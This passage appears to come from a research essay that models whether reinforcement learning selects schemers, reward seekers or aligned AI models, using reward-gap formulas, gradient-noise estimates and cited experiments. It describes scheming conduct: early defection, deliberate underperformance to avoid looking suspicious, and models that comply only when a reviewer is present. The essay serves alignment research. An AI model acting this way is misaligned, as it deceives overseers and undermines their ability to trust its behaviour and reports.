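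To test the starting-conditions model, Geodesic suggests giving an AI a harmless trait that can't affect its reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its written reasoning. Researchers would vary how often the trait appears before reinforcement learning and measure how often it appears afterwards. By the equation above, a trait present in 60 percent of early successes should end up in more than 90 percent of later ones, and a trait present in 40 percent should nearly vanish. If both stayed at their starting rates, rich-get-richer dynamics would be too weak to matter. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results depend on luck.

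The tools for this exist. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to produce a particular quotation 20 percent of the time, and random lines of film dialogue otherwise, to control how likely a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins. Young, one of the researchers behind Geodesic's model, describes a project that tests which ways of preparing a model before reinforcement learning prevent an early form of training-gaming.

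Motives are harder to measure than mentions of goblins, because a model may stop writing about reward while still caring about it. The grader gap that OpenAI researchers measured in the o3 checkpoints avoids this problem, because it doesn't rely on written reasoning. Measuring it at many points in a run, for models with different starting mixtures, would test whether an early lead in reward seeking grows. It still wouldn't separate reward seekers from schemers, so finding out which of the two wins would also require situations where they act differently, such as an honest test.

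## Expected reward of the three kinds of model, added up

A schemer loses reward when it defects too early, and an aligned model loses reward when it adds input checks that nobody wanted. Which of them earns more depends on the sizes of these losses. Let $R^*$ be the expected reward of an equally capable model that makes none of the mistakes described so far and knows the grader's preferences as well as any model can. Each kind of model earns $R^*$ minus its own losses:

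$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{schemer}}] = R^* - O - D - M$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{seeker}}] = R^* - M$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{aligned}}] = R^* - A - V$$

Here $O$ is the loss from overhead, $D$ from early defection, $M$ from misjudging the grader, $A$ from missing the grader's preferred reading of ambiguous requests, and $V$ from value departures. The residual gap between the aligned model and the schemer is therefore

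$$\Delta = (O + D + M) - (A + V).$$

If two kinds of model lose reward for the same reason, such as occasionally misreading an instruction, only the difference between their losses belongs in the formula. The formula also describes a single moment in training. A model that learns more slowly than the others would have a lower $R^*$ for a while.

### Why a schemer can't beat an ideal reward seeker

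Only one ranking follows from logic alone. Suppose a schemer and a reward seeker have the same abilities and the same beliefs. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that those abilities allow, counting a model's reasoning as part of its policy. The schemer follows some policy $\pi_S$ in $\Pi$. An ideal reward seeker follows whichever policy in $\Pi$ has the highest expected reward, so it expects to earn

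$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi_S].$$

If the schemer had found a better way to earn reward, the reward seeker could copy it, including any reasoning about paperclips. The two earn equal reward only if the schemer's policy also maximises reward. A fully patient schemer whose extra reasoning never affects its work would meet this condition.

This proof calculates expected reward from the models' shared beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose both models think there is a 60 percent chance that the grader rewards overriding an instruction, but it never does. The reward seeker overrides the instruction and earns 0. The schemer follows the instruction because a reviewer might notice disobedience, and it earns 1. The ranking holds for the models' actual reward only if their beliefs about the grader are accurate.

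Caution can also reduce a model's reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In an ungameable environment, a schemer would have no cheating to hide, but it might still underperform to hide how capable it is.

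Earning the most reward also doesn't guarantee that a motive survives. Redwood Research describes influence-seekers, which give up current reward to keep their influence. They might outlast reward seekers, especially if developers discard models that visibly seek reward. In addition, basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so return and episode reward favour the same behaviour. They can favour different behaviour when an episode contains several rewards.

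### Why logic doesn't rank schemers against aligned models

An aligned model could copy a schemer's policy as easily as a reward seeker could, but doing so wouldn't serve its goal. The overly thorough coding model adds checks even though it can predict that leaving them out would earn more reward. The schemer could likewise copy the aligned model, but it abandons the task when it detects what looks like a chance to gain power. Each gives up some reward to pursue its goal, and the definitions don't determine which gives up more.

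In the special case where the aligned model wants exactly what the grader rewards and knows what that is, $A$ and $V$ are both zero. The model then earns $R^*$, which no equally capable model can exceed.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests another way for an aligned model to match a schemer. Developers could aim for a model that wants its future behaviour in deployment to be good. Like a schemer, this model would have a long-term reason to score well in training, so it would leave out the checks even if it thought they were wise. But it would have overhead of its own, and its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

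### Illustrative totals

The table adds up the main worked examples for each loss, with overhead rounded up to 0.0001. In the last column, the developer has stated the grading standard in the request and reduced the aligned model's value departures to a quarter.

| Source of loss | Schemer | Reward seeker | Aligned model | Aligned model after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
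| Early defection | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged grading | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Value departures | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | **0.0021** | **0.001** | **0.0045** | **0.0005** |

Before the changes, the schemer earns 0.0024 more than the aligned model. Afterwards, the aligned model earns 0.0016 more than the schemer and 0.0005 more than the reward seeker. This doesn't contradict the copying argument, because the reward seeker in the table misjudges its grader and so is not an ideal reward seeker.

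These inputs are invented, so the totals are not evidence that either kind of model earns more in real training. Which model leads depends on the inputs, and other reasonable choices also change the result. If the schemer uses 200 of its 2,000 reasoning tokens for its long-term goal in every episode, its overhead rises to 0.008, and the aligned model leads by 0.0055 without any help from the developer. If value departures affect 2 percent of episodes instead of 0.5 percent, the schemer leads by 0.0084.

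The table also leaves out some of the schemer's possible losses. Using the figures from the earlier examples, underperforming on safety research and helping other copies would add 0.0018 to the schemer's loss and cut its lead to 0.0006. If the aligned model also knew the grader's preferences as well as the schemer did, its loss on ambiguous requests would fall to 0.0005, and the aligned model would lead by 0.0014.

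The last column gives an optimistic estimate of the effect of stating the standard, because it applies only if the aligned model accepts the standard completely. If the model still lost 0.0005 on ambiguous requests because it sometimes preferred its own reading of the user's wishes, it would exactly tie with the reward seeker. The other models would also read the standard, so they might misjudge the grader less often. If that halved their loss from misjudging it, the aligned model and the reward seeker would also tie.

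### More capable models and better graders

The schemer's losses come from limited skill or from impatience. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect skill to matter more for schemers than for simpler motives. A drive to close every bracket earns reward no matter how badly the model plans, but a desire for paperclips earns reward only if the model correctly works out what serves that desire. A more capable schemer should need a smaller share of its reasoning for its long-term goal and should recognise tests better. It should also judge graders more accurately, although the o3 checkpoints suggest that it may guess about them more often.

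The aligned model should get better at understanding ambiguous requests as it becomes more capable, but value departures don't come from a lack of skill. A more capable model that is too cautious about bad input will find more things to check.

Suppose greater capability cuts every loss except value departures to a tenth. With the original figures, the schemer's lead shrinks from 0.0024 to about 0.002. With the developer's changes, the aligned model goes from leading the schemer by 0.0016 to trailing it by about 0.0003. Greater capability therefore leaves the schemer ahead in both cases, unless training also corrects the aligned model's values.

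Better graders mostly help the aligned model. A schemer gains less from studying a reward model with fewer quirks, and better monitoring penalises more of its early undermining. A more accurate grader may also penalise value departures more consistently, which lowers the aligned model's reward at first but gives training more chances to correct those departures.

Some improvements do little about schemers. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that grading each step of the work instead of the final outcome wouldn't make schemers any less fit, since they pursue whatever earns reward. It also predicts that matching rewards to developers' intentions will become harder as training tasks get more difficult. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that adding more varied tasks isn't enough to expose a competent reward seeker, because it adapts to each new grader.

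### Losses that move together

Adding the losses assumes that they fall in different episodes. A schemer that mistakes an ordinary task for a loyalty test might misjudge the grader and also try to escape in the same episode, but it can lose that episode's reward only once. If all its early defections happened in episodes where it had already lost the reward by misjudging the grader, its total loss would be 0.0011 instead of 0.0021.

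Reducing one loss can increase another. A schemer can avoid false alarms by checking its situation more carefully, but the checks add to its overhead. Using 200 of 2,000 tokens for checks in every episode would reduce its reward by 0.008 and prevent a loss of at most 0.001 from false alarms, so it would get more reward by accepting an occasional false alarm.

In the worked examples, knowing the grader's preferences gains a model 0.0025 on ambiguous requests, while wrong guesses about them lose it 0.001 on clear ones. A model that can't guess on ambiguous requests without also guessing on clear ones still gains 0.0015 overall, so training would tend to strengthen both habits. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical response to Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, quotes their description of metagaming as "convergently useful reasoning".

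Overhead and misjudged grading might also rise together, since both involve thinking about training, but the link is loose. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is consistent with a link, because the late o3 checkpoint worked very hard to decode hints that it should have ignored. But on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. A model can evidently act on a belief about its grader without writing any reasoning about it.

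### The closest existing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the training reward of models with known, different motives on the same sound tasks. The experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues comes closest. They fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on about 11,300 synthetic documents and 718 example tasks. This taught it to want to help as many people as possible over time, and to follow rules only because of their consequences. They call the result a benign schemer. When it follows an unhelpful company policy in front of a reviewer, its usual reason is that being shut down would prevent it from helping people later. They trained a control version of Kimi on only 100 of the example tasks, which taught it to recognise oversight.

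Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a company policy that served some users badly. In the sales setting, for example, selling the expensive plan earned 1 and any other outcome earned 0. The share of watched episodes in which a model followed the policy is therefore a rough measure of its reward. Before reinforcement learning, these shares were:

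| Company policy | Benign schemer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everyone the expensive plan | 9.9% | 47.3% |
| Pass sensitive questions to a weaker model | 19.4% | 95.8% |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The benign schemer started with lower reward in all three settings, mainly because its goal conflicted with the policies. It usually helped the user even when watched, so its lower reward looks more like the effect of a very large value departure than of scheming.

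Training changed the order. In the sales setting, the benign schemer followed the policy in every watched test episode within eight training steps, and a trained control did so almost every time. In the code-checking setting, a trained benign schemer followed the policy in 97 to 100 percent of watched episodes, but a trained control still hardly ever did. Trained benign schemers also reasoned about oversight in nearly all the watched episodes where they complied, which suggests that this extra reasoning loses them little reward on tasks this easy.

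The study also gives a rough idea of how much reward a model could lose by defecting early. Every training episode included a file showing that a reviewer was present. Trained Kimi models broke the policy about half the time when the researchers tested them without any such information. If one training episode in 100 had lacked the file, a model that behaved this way would have lost about 0.005 of reward, five times the loss from early defection in the table of totals. A version based on another model, Qwen3.8-27B, followed the policy at least 99 percent of the time without the file and would have lost almost nothing.

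Two training runs with Qwen3.8-27B come closer to isolating motive. An AI classifier attributed 95 to 98 percent of the model's compliance to benign scheming in one run, and about 80 percent to simply following the policy in the other. By the end, both models complied in most watched episodes, so models with quite different motives earned similar rewards. But the researchers had not yet checked the classifier against human judgments.

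None of these comparisons is precise enough to measure a gap of 0.0024. The 95 percent interval for the benign schemer's starting compliance in sales runs from 5.3 to 17.7 percent, a width about fifty times that gap. The benign schemer and the control also differ in more than motive, possibly because the extra fine-tuning changed how well the models work. On a separate test of sabotage, versions of the benign schemer submitted their work in 60 to 88 percent of episodes, while the control did so in only 8 to 12 percent, mostly because it ran out of room to finish.

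### An experiment that would measure the gap

To compare the three kinds of model directly, researchers would give three copies of one base model the same amount of fine-tuning: one to be aligned, one to want reward, and one to have a long-term goal that makes reward useful. A fourth copy, trained on an equal amount of neutral text, would show how much the fine-tuning itself changed performance. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that earlier work on installing deceptive behaviour shifted scores on standard benchmarks by 1 to 6 percent in either direction. Even a 1 percent shift in reward would be about four times the schemer's lead in the table.

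Putting all the motives into one network would avoid some of this problem, because they would share the same weights. Researchers would then compare the average reward of the attempts that each motive drives, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the motive's effective reward. Barzdukas and colleagues measured something similar by starting the model's answer with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" and checking its accuracy. Researchers could instead start the model's reasoning with a statement of each motive and compare the rewards, but a model that continues a schemer's reasoning may only be role-playing.

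The tasks could be coding problems with carefully checked tests. Researchers would add vague requests, misleading cues about the grader and staged chances to gain power, and they could remove each separately. If the schemer's reward shortfall disappeared when they removed the staged chances, early defection would be the likely cause. They would measure reward before any reinforcement learning and again during it, because training could change the models' motives. Each time, they would need to check that the models still had their original motives, for example by giving them opposite beliefs about the grader and the user.

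Measuring the whole gap of 0.0024 at once would take roughly 350,000 attempts per copy if each copy passed about half its tasks. Testing the rare situations separately would take far fewer. In the example of misjudged grading, misleading cues appear in one episode in 200, so an average loss of 0.001 means a loss of 0.2 in the episodes that contain them, which a few hundred attempts would reveal. Researchers could then multiply that loss by how often such cues occur in real training, which only developers can count from their own task logs.

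## Whether gradient descent can detect a tiny reward gap

Individual scores vary so much that researchers would need about 350,000 attempts from each model to measure a reward gap of 0.0024. Training has the same problem because gradient descent adjusts a model using the scores of individual attempts, and chance passes and failures can hide a small difference in reward between motives.

### One update, step by step

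Suppose the model attempts the meeting function eight times. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all forty tests and 0 otherwise, and six attempts pass. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks an update of the GRPO algorithm into four steps. The model samples a group of attempts, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it changes the weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Here the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass counts as +0.58 and each fail as −1.73.

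Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, as Chen, Li and colleagues note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). If three of the passing attempts began with a sentence about gaining power later, the update makes that sentence more likely, even if the code would have passed without it. On the next task, the same sentence might open two failed attempts, and the update makes it less likely. Over many tasks, these chance updates partly cancel, while any real effect the sentence has on the score remains.

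### The push and the noise

Suppose a single number $\theta$ sets the share $p$ of episodes in which the higher-earning of two motives drives the model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

This motive earns $\delta$ more than the other on average, and the reward in each episode also varies at random with standard deviation $\sigma$. After an episode with reward $R$, a basic policy-gradient update changes $\theta$ by

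$$\Delta\theta = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(R-b)\,(1-p) & \text{if the higher-earning motive drove the episode}\\ -\alpha\,(R-b)\,p & \text{if the other motive did,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ the average reward. The first case has probability $p$ and the second $1-p$, so the average change per episode is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha\,p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

This is the steady push towards the higher-earning motive. The random part of the change has a variance of about $\alpha^2\sigma^2p(1-p)$. Over $n$ episodes the push adds up to $n\alpha p(1-p)\delta$. The random changes partly cancel, so they typically add up to only $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The push is therefore larger once

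$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

The learning rate drops out because it scales both sides equally. The formula assumes that $p$ changes little over the $n$ episodes.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derived the same two terms for a learner that chooses between two actions. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step but keeps the ratio of push to noise the same.

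### How many episodes it takes

When half of all attempts pass, a reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the illustrative totals, the schemer earned 0.0024 more than the aligned model, and after the developer's changes the aligned model earned 0.0005 more than the reward seeker. The table applies the formula to both gaps. The last column shows how often, in a run of 164,000 episodes, noise would outweigh the push and so favour the lower-earning motive.

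| Gap | Share of episodes with one of the motives | Episodes needed | Wrong direction after 164,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 50% | 174,000 | 17% |
| 0.0005 | 50% | 4 million | 42% |
| 0.0024 | 1% | 4.4 million | 42% |

The run length comes from Rad and colleagues, who trained a small model for two passes over 10,239 coding problems, with eight attempts at each. That run is almost long enough for the first case. In the other two, the result would be only slightly better than chance.

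Even at the threshold, noise outweighs the reward gap in about 16 percent of runs. Four times as many episodes would cut this to about 2 percent. For the first row, that means 694,000 episodes, or about 350,000 for each motive, the same number researchers would need to measure the gap directly.

Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 episodes per step. At that rate, detecting the gap in the first row would take 85 steps, and detecting those in the other rows would take about 2,000. Detecting a gap one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many episodes. A run of 164,000 episodes can just detect a gap of 0.0025, and a run of 16 million can just detect a gap of 0.00025.

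### Step size and the comparison with evolution

The learning rate affects how far the push and the noise move the model, but not which of them is larger. In the first row, after 174,000 episodes with $\alpha = 0.001$, the push raises the higher-earning motive's share from 50 to about 53 percent, and a typical random movement is just as large. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the push alone raises the share to about 72 percent, but noise could easily leave it near 50. If a run is too short to detect the gap, a small learning rate leaves the mixture of motives roughly as it was, while a large one can shift it at random.

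Population genetics has a similar result. According to the nearly neutral theory, which the geneticist Tomoko Ohta developed in the 1970s, a mutation with a very small advantage spreads or disappears mostly by chance. This happens when the advantage is smaller than about one divided by the population size. Fabbricatore and Palyulin set their equations beside those of Motoo Kimura, who described how selection and chance change the frequency of a gene. Matching the terms, $\alpha\delta$ plays the part of the advantage and $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ the part of one over the population size. A reward gap is therefore nearly neutral when, roughly,

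$$\delta < \alpha\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 0.0025, so a gap of 0.0024 is nearly neutral. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit falls to 0.00025, and both gaps in the table would outweigh the noise in a long enough run. Averaging each update over more episodes also lowers the limit. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate for the single number that sets the motive. The learning rates that developers report, such as $5\times10^{-7}$ in Chen and colleagues' experiments, apply to individual weights, so they can't be used in this formula.

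Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the same idea to equally good solutions. In their analysis, GRPO keeps the shares of such solutions constant on average, but sampling noise changes them at random until one solution takes over. In genetics, the chance that a neutral variant takes over equals its starting share. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the same rule for a word in a body of text where new writing keeps replacing old. If the rule held for motives, a scheming motive that began in 4 percent of episodes and earned exactly the same reward as the alternatives would take over in one run in 25.

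The comparison with genetic drift fails in several ways. A gene variant that dies out can return only if the mutation happens again, but a model can keep a rare motive at a very low probability. Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equations contain an extra term that pushes the learner away from always choosing the same action. Chen and colleagues calculated that when one of two options is chosen more than about 82 percent of the time, random rewards without clipping tend to make the split more even. Noise in training may therefore be less likely to eliminate a motive completely than genetic drift is to eliminate a gene variant.

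Motives also share weights, so strengthening one can change another. Gradient descent can turn one motive into another by small steps that raise reward, whereas genetic mutations arise whether or not they help. Finally, unlike pure genetic drift, training can favour the more common variant, through the rich-get-richer effect that Barzdukas and colleagues proved. While a model still fails many tasks, this effect could easily be stronger than that of a 0.0024 reward gap.

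### Comparing attempts at the same task

Much of the noise in rewards comes from differences between tasks. Suppose the model passes half of its tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 over all episodes but only 0.3 among attempts at the same task. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so 0.5 overstates the noise. With 0.3 in the formula, detecting a gap of 0.0024 takes 62,500 episodes instead of 174,000. Estimating each task's average from only eight attempts adds some noise, which raises the number to about 71,000.

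Noise also falls as the model improves. When the model passes 99 percent of attempts at every task, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a gap of 0.0024 would take only about 6,900 episodes to detect. A gap that had no visible effect earlier could therefore affect late training, provided it hadn't shrunk too.

The comparison requires both motives to appear. At $p = 0.0001$, a gap of 0.0024 takes about 430 million episodes to detect, and if every attempt has the same motive, no number of episodes is enough. The model also learns nothing from groups with identical rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, points out that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. They leave a run with fewer useful episodes than its total, but they add no noise.

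### Gaps that come from a few kinds of task

The formula spreads the gap evenly over all episodes, but most of the losses in the illustrative totals come from rare situations. For example, the average loss of 0.001 from misjudged grading comes from the one episode in 200 that has a misleading cue, where the schemer loses 0.2. Detecting an average gap of 0.001 takes about a million episodes, while detecting a gap of 0.2 takes only 25 affected episodes, or about 5,000 episodes in all.

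Training could therefore teach the schemer to ignore misleading cues about 200 times sooner than it could make scheming rarer. Once the schemer ignores them, a weaker scheming motive would earn no more reward on those tasks. The same is true of an aligned model's value departures. If it added the unwanted input checks in only half of its attempts, training could remove that habit within about 1,250 episodes, compared with 250,000 for the average loss of 0.002.

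Local correction has less of an advantage if misleading cues share no feature that the model recognises. But a model that can recognise a cue well enough to act on it can probably also learn to stop acting on similar cues. For the gaps in the table, training is therefore much more likely to change the model's behaviour than its motive.

### Reasons in text and reasons in the weights

When a schemer writes down its reasons, they become part of the text that training reinforces. If the reasons appear in some attempts and not in others, the situation resembles the one the formula describes. Each update makes the written reasons more or less likely, mostly because of unrelated luck.

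A motive held in the weights may be active in all eight attempts, whatever the model writes. Gradient descent can still change the weights behind it, but only through the tokens whose probabilities those weights affect. On an ordinary task, a slightly weaker scheming motive might leave every token's probability unchanged, so random differences in reward would neither strengthen nor weaken the motive. Training would act on it only where it changed what the model did, for example by leading the model to abandon the task in some attempts for an apparent chance at power.

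Credit assignment of this kind is less noisy than the formula implies. A schemer that defected by mistake once in every 1,000 episodes would do so 164 times in a run of 164,000, and each time the update would mainly affect the weights that produced the defection. That is a strong signal, though it might only make the schemer more cautious.

Real models probably combine both forms. The weights make the model likely to write a sentence about future power, and that sentence can then influence what the model does next. Nobody has measured how training divides credit between the two.

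### Normalisation, clipping and penalties

Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge a tiny difference. Suppose a grader gives partial credit, and seven attempts score 0.950 while the eighth scores 0.951. After normalisation, the eighth attempt counts as +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A consistent difference of 0.001 can therefore have a large effect when everything else in the group is equal. If one attempt fails outright, the same difference almost disappears. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so small differences stay small.

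Normalisation can also introduce errors larger than the gap. According to research that Gupta and Joshi cite, comparing attempts within a group underestimates how good a successful attempt is on hard tasks and overestimates it on easy ones. If a model reasoned about its long-term goal mainly on hard tasks, this bias could affect that reasoning more than the reasoning's real effect on reward did.

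Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a token, typically to about 20 percent in either direction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that its correction was at most one-seventeenth, or about 6 percent, of the raw training signal. But a reward gap of 0.0024 is only about 0.5 percent of a noise level of 0.5, so a distortion well under 6 percent could still outweigh the gap if clipping consistently favoured one motive. Clipping allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely, so it would probably favour whichever motive was more common.

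Some developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, using a measure of difference called KL divergence. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty training settles at a balance point instead of continuing to the extreme. In the one-number model, the balance point for a gap of $\delta$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\theta^* = \theta_{\text{start}} + \frac{\delta}{\beta}.$$

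If $\beta = 0.01$ and the two motives start out equally common, a reward gap of 0.0024 can raise the higher-earning motive's share to at most 56 percent, however long training continues. With $\beta = 0.001$, the limit is 92 percent. Rad et al. and Chen et al. both set the penalty $\beta$ to zero, so this limit doesn't apply to their experiments.

### Training with noisy rewards

Rad and colleagues tested how well training works with a faulty grader. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python code, and flipped some of the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, averaged over five runs per setting.

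| Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Difference in expected reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In the last row, a difference of 0.1 in favour of wrong answers destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The true difference may have been larger, because the software gave zero reward to answers that ran past the length limit, and Rad and colleagues suspect that this made the grader even more misleading than they intended. Still, the experiment shows that training can act on a difference much smaller than the noise. It is weaker evidence about a gap of 0.0024, which by the formula would take about 1,700 times as many episodes to detect as a gap of 0.1.

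The middle rows suggest that the formula overestimates how quickly training changes a model. If a single number controlled whether the model wrote correct code, the push from a reward difference of 0.3 would exceed the noise after about 25 episodes. In practice, accuracy had risen by only 2 to 3 points after 164,000 episodes. Learning to program involves many skills, and the push has to change all of them. A motive that depends on many parts of a network might also change much more slowly than the formula predicts.

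Random grading errors also shrink the reward gap between motives. If the grader wrongly flips 10 percent of rewards, 80 percent of the gap remains, and detecting a gap that was originally 0.0024 takes 271,000 episodes instead of 174,000. If it flips 40 percent, 20 percent of the gap remains, and detection takes 4.3 million episodes.

Training can pick up large reward differences even through that much noise. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 problems with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But in the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, so tolerance for noise depends heavily on the model.

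Another result in the survey supports the $p(1-p)\delta$ form of the push. In controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers made the grader reward wrong answers that contained a particular word. The damage depended on the extra reward the word earned multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. For a rare behaviour, $p(1-p)\delta$ is nearly equal to this product. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct grader. When a word earned the extra reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

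### Training with random rewards

Random rewards remove the gap altogether. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), for example, each answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it is correct. All behaviours earn the same reward on average, so any consistent change in the model must come from the algorithm or from the model's existing tendencies.

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards* links the gains to a behaviour learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they don't run, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65 to more than 90 percent with spurious rewards. The paper attributes this to clipping, which it says amplifies behaviour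 that is already likely.

Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers also improved without clipping, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable at around step 150. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that already answers most questions correctly. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

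Memorisation may also have contributed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on newer problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

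These experiments show that a habit can become much more common even when it earns no extra reward, and that the size of the increase depends on the model and the details of the algorithm. None of them measured motives, but the same process could strengthen whichever motive a model started with, even if another motive earned slightly more reward.

### How much slack training leaves

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to one where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they make some money now and then. The less slack there is, the stronger the reason not to expect a kind of model that earns slightly less than it could. Carlsmith admits that the concept is imprecise and may be misleading.

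He suspects that the differences between schemers and other models are often too small to matter. He writes that saving 0.1 percent of computation or 0.0001 percent of parameters could easily be "in the noise" compared with how much room a model has for written reasoning or how early developers stop training. In that case, predictions depend on how likely each kind of model seemed beforehand.

The opposing view is that a model's lower loss or higher reward is a strong reason to expect training to produce it, even without a detailed account of how. Gradient descent is designed to find such models, and it regularly produces abilities whose step-by-step development nobody could have predicted. On this view, the possibility that training gets stuck on a worse model complicates the argument but doesn't refute it.

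One reply is that reinforcement learning gives less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the correct next token, while in reinforcement learning it only scores what the model tries. Carlsmith also has the impression that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning.

The noisy-reward experiments support the view that gradient descent can detect reward differences of 0.1 or more, which changed the model substantially in a fairly short run. For gaps of 0.0024 or less, Carlsmith's doubts seem more justified, at least in runs of a few hundred thousand episodes. Gradient descent could detect such gaps in much longer runs if the gaps lasted, but the rare mistakes that cause them would probably disappear first.

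Carlsmith suggests that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data, and he leans towards doing so because the result would be easier to predict. He considers it wishful thinking to hope that slack will leave room for an aligned model in particular. But reducing slack favours whichever motive earns more reward, so with the illustrative totals, longer training would have favoured the schemer over the aligned model unless the developer had made the changes first.

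## Length and compute penalties as a way to widen the gap

Longer training helps whichever kind of model already earns more reward, so a developer worried about schemers might first try to make aligned models earn more. One proposal is to penalize all models for reasoning, which should hurt schemers most if they think about power as well as the task. Carlsmith mentions several ways to apply this pressure, including giving models less time, limiting their computing power, and making them plan in writing that people can read. If the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning is much larger than the advantage of its simpler goal, he thinks even moderate pressure for speed might be enough.

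### A price per token

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token the model writes:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the price of each. If a schemer and an aligned model do the task equally well, the penalty creates a reward gap of

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \lambda\,(\bar{T}_{\text{schemer}} - \bar{T}_{\text{aligned}}),$$

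where the bars denote averages over all tasks.

Suppose the length penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and the schemer writes 50 tokens about its long-term goal in every episode, so it loses 0.0005 per episode. The aligned model has no such goal to write about, but it may think longer about other things, such as what kind of cleanup would help when the developer asks it to "clean up this function". If it spends 500 extra tokens on ambiguous requests like this one, and they make up 10 percent of tasks, it also averages 50 extra tokens per episode and loses 0.0005. The penalty then doesn't widen the reward gap between the two models, and a higher penalty would raise both losses equally.

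| Model | Extra tokens | Share of tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer that reasons about its goal every time | 50 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| Schemer that relies on habits | 200 | 0.1% | 0.000002 |
| Reward seeker that briefly considers the grader | 20 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Aligned model that thinks about ambiguous requests | 500 | 10% | 0.0005 |

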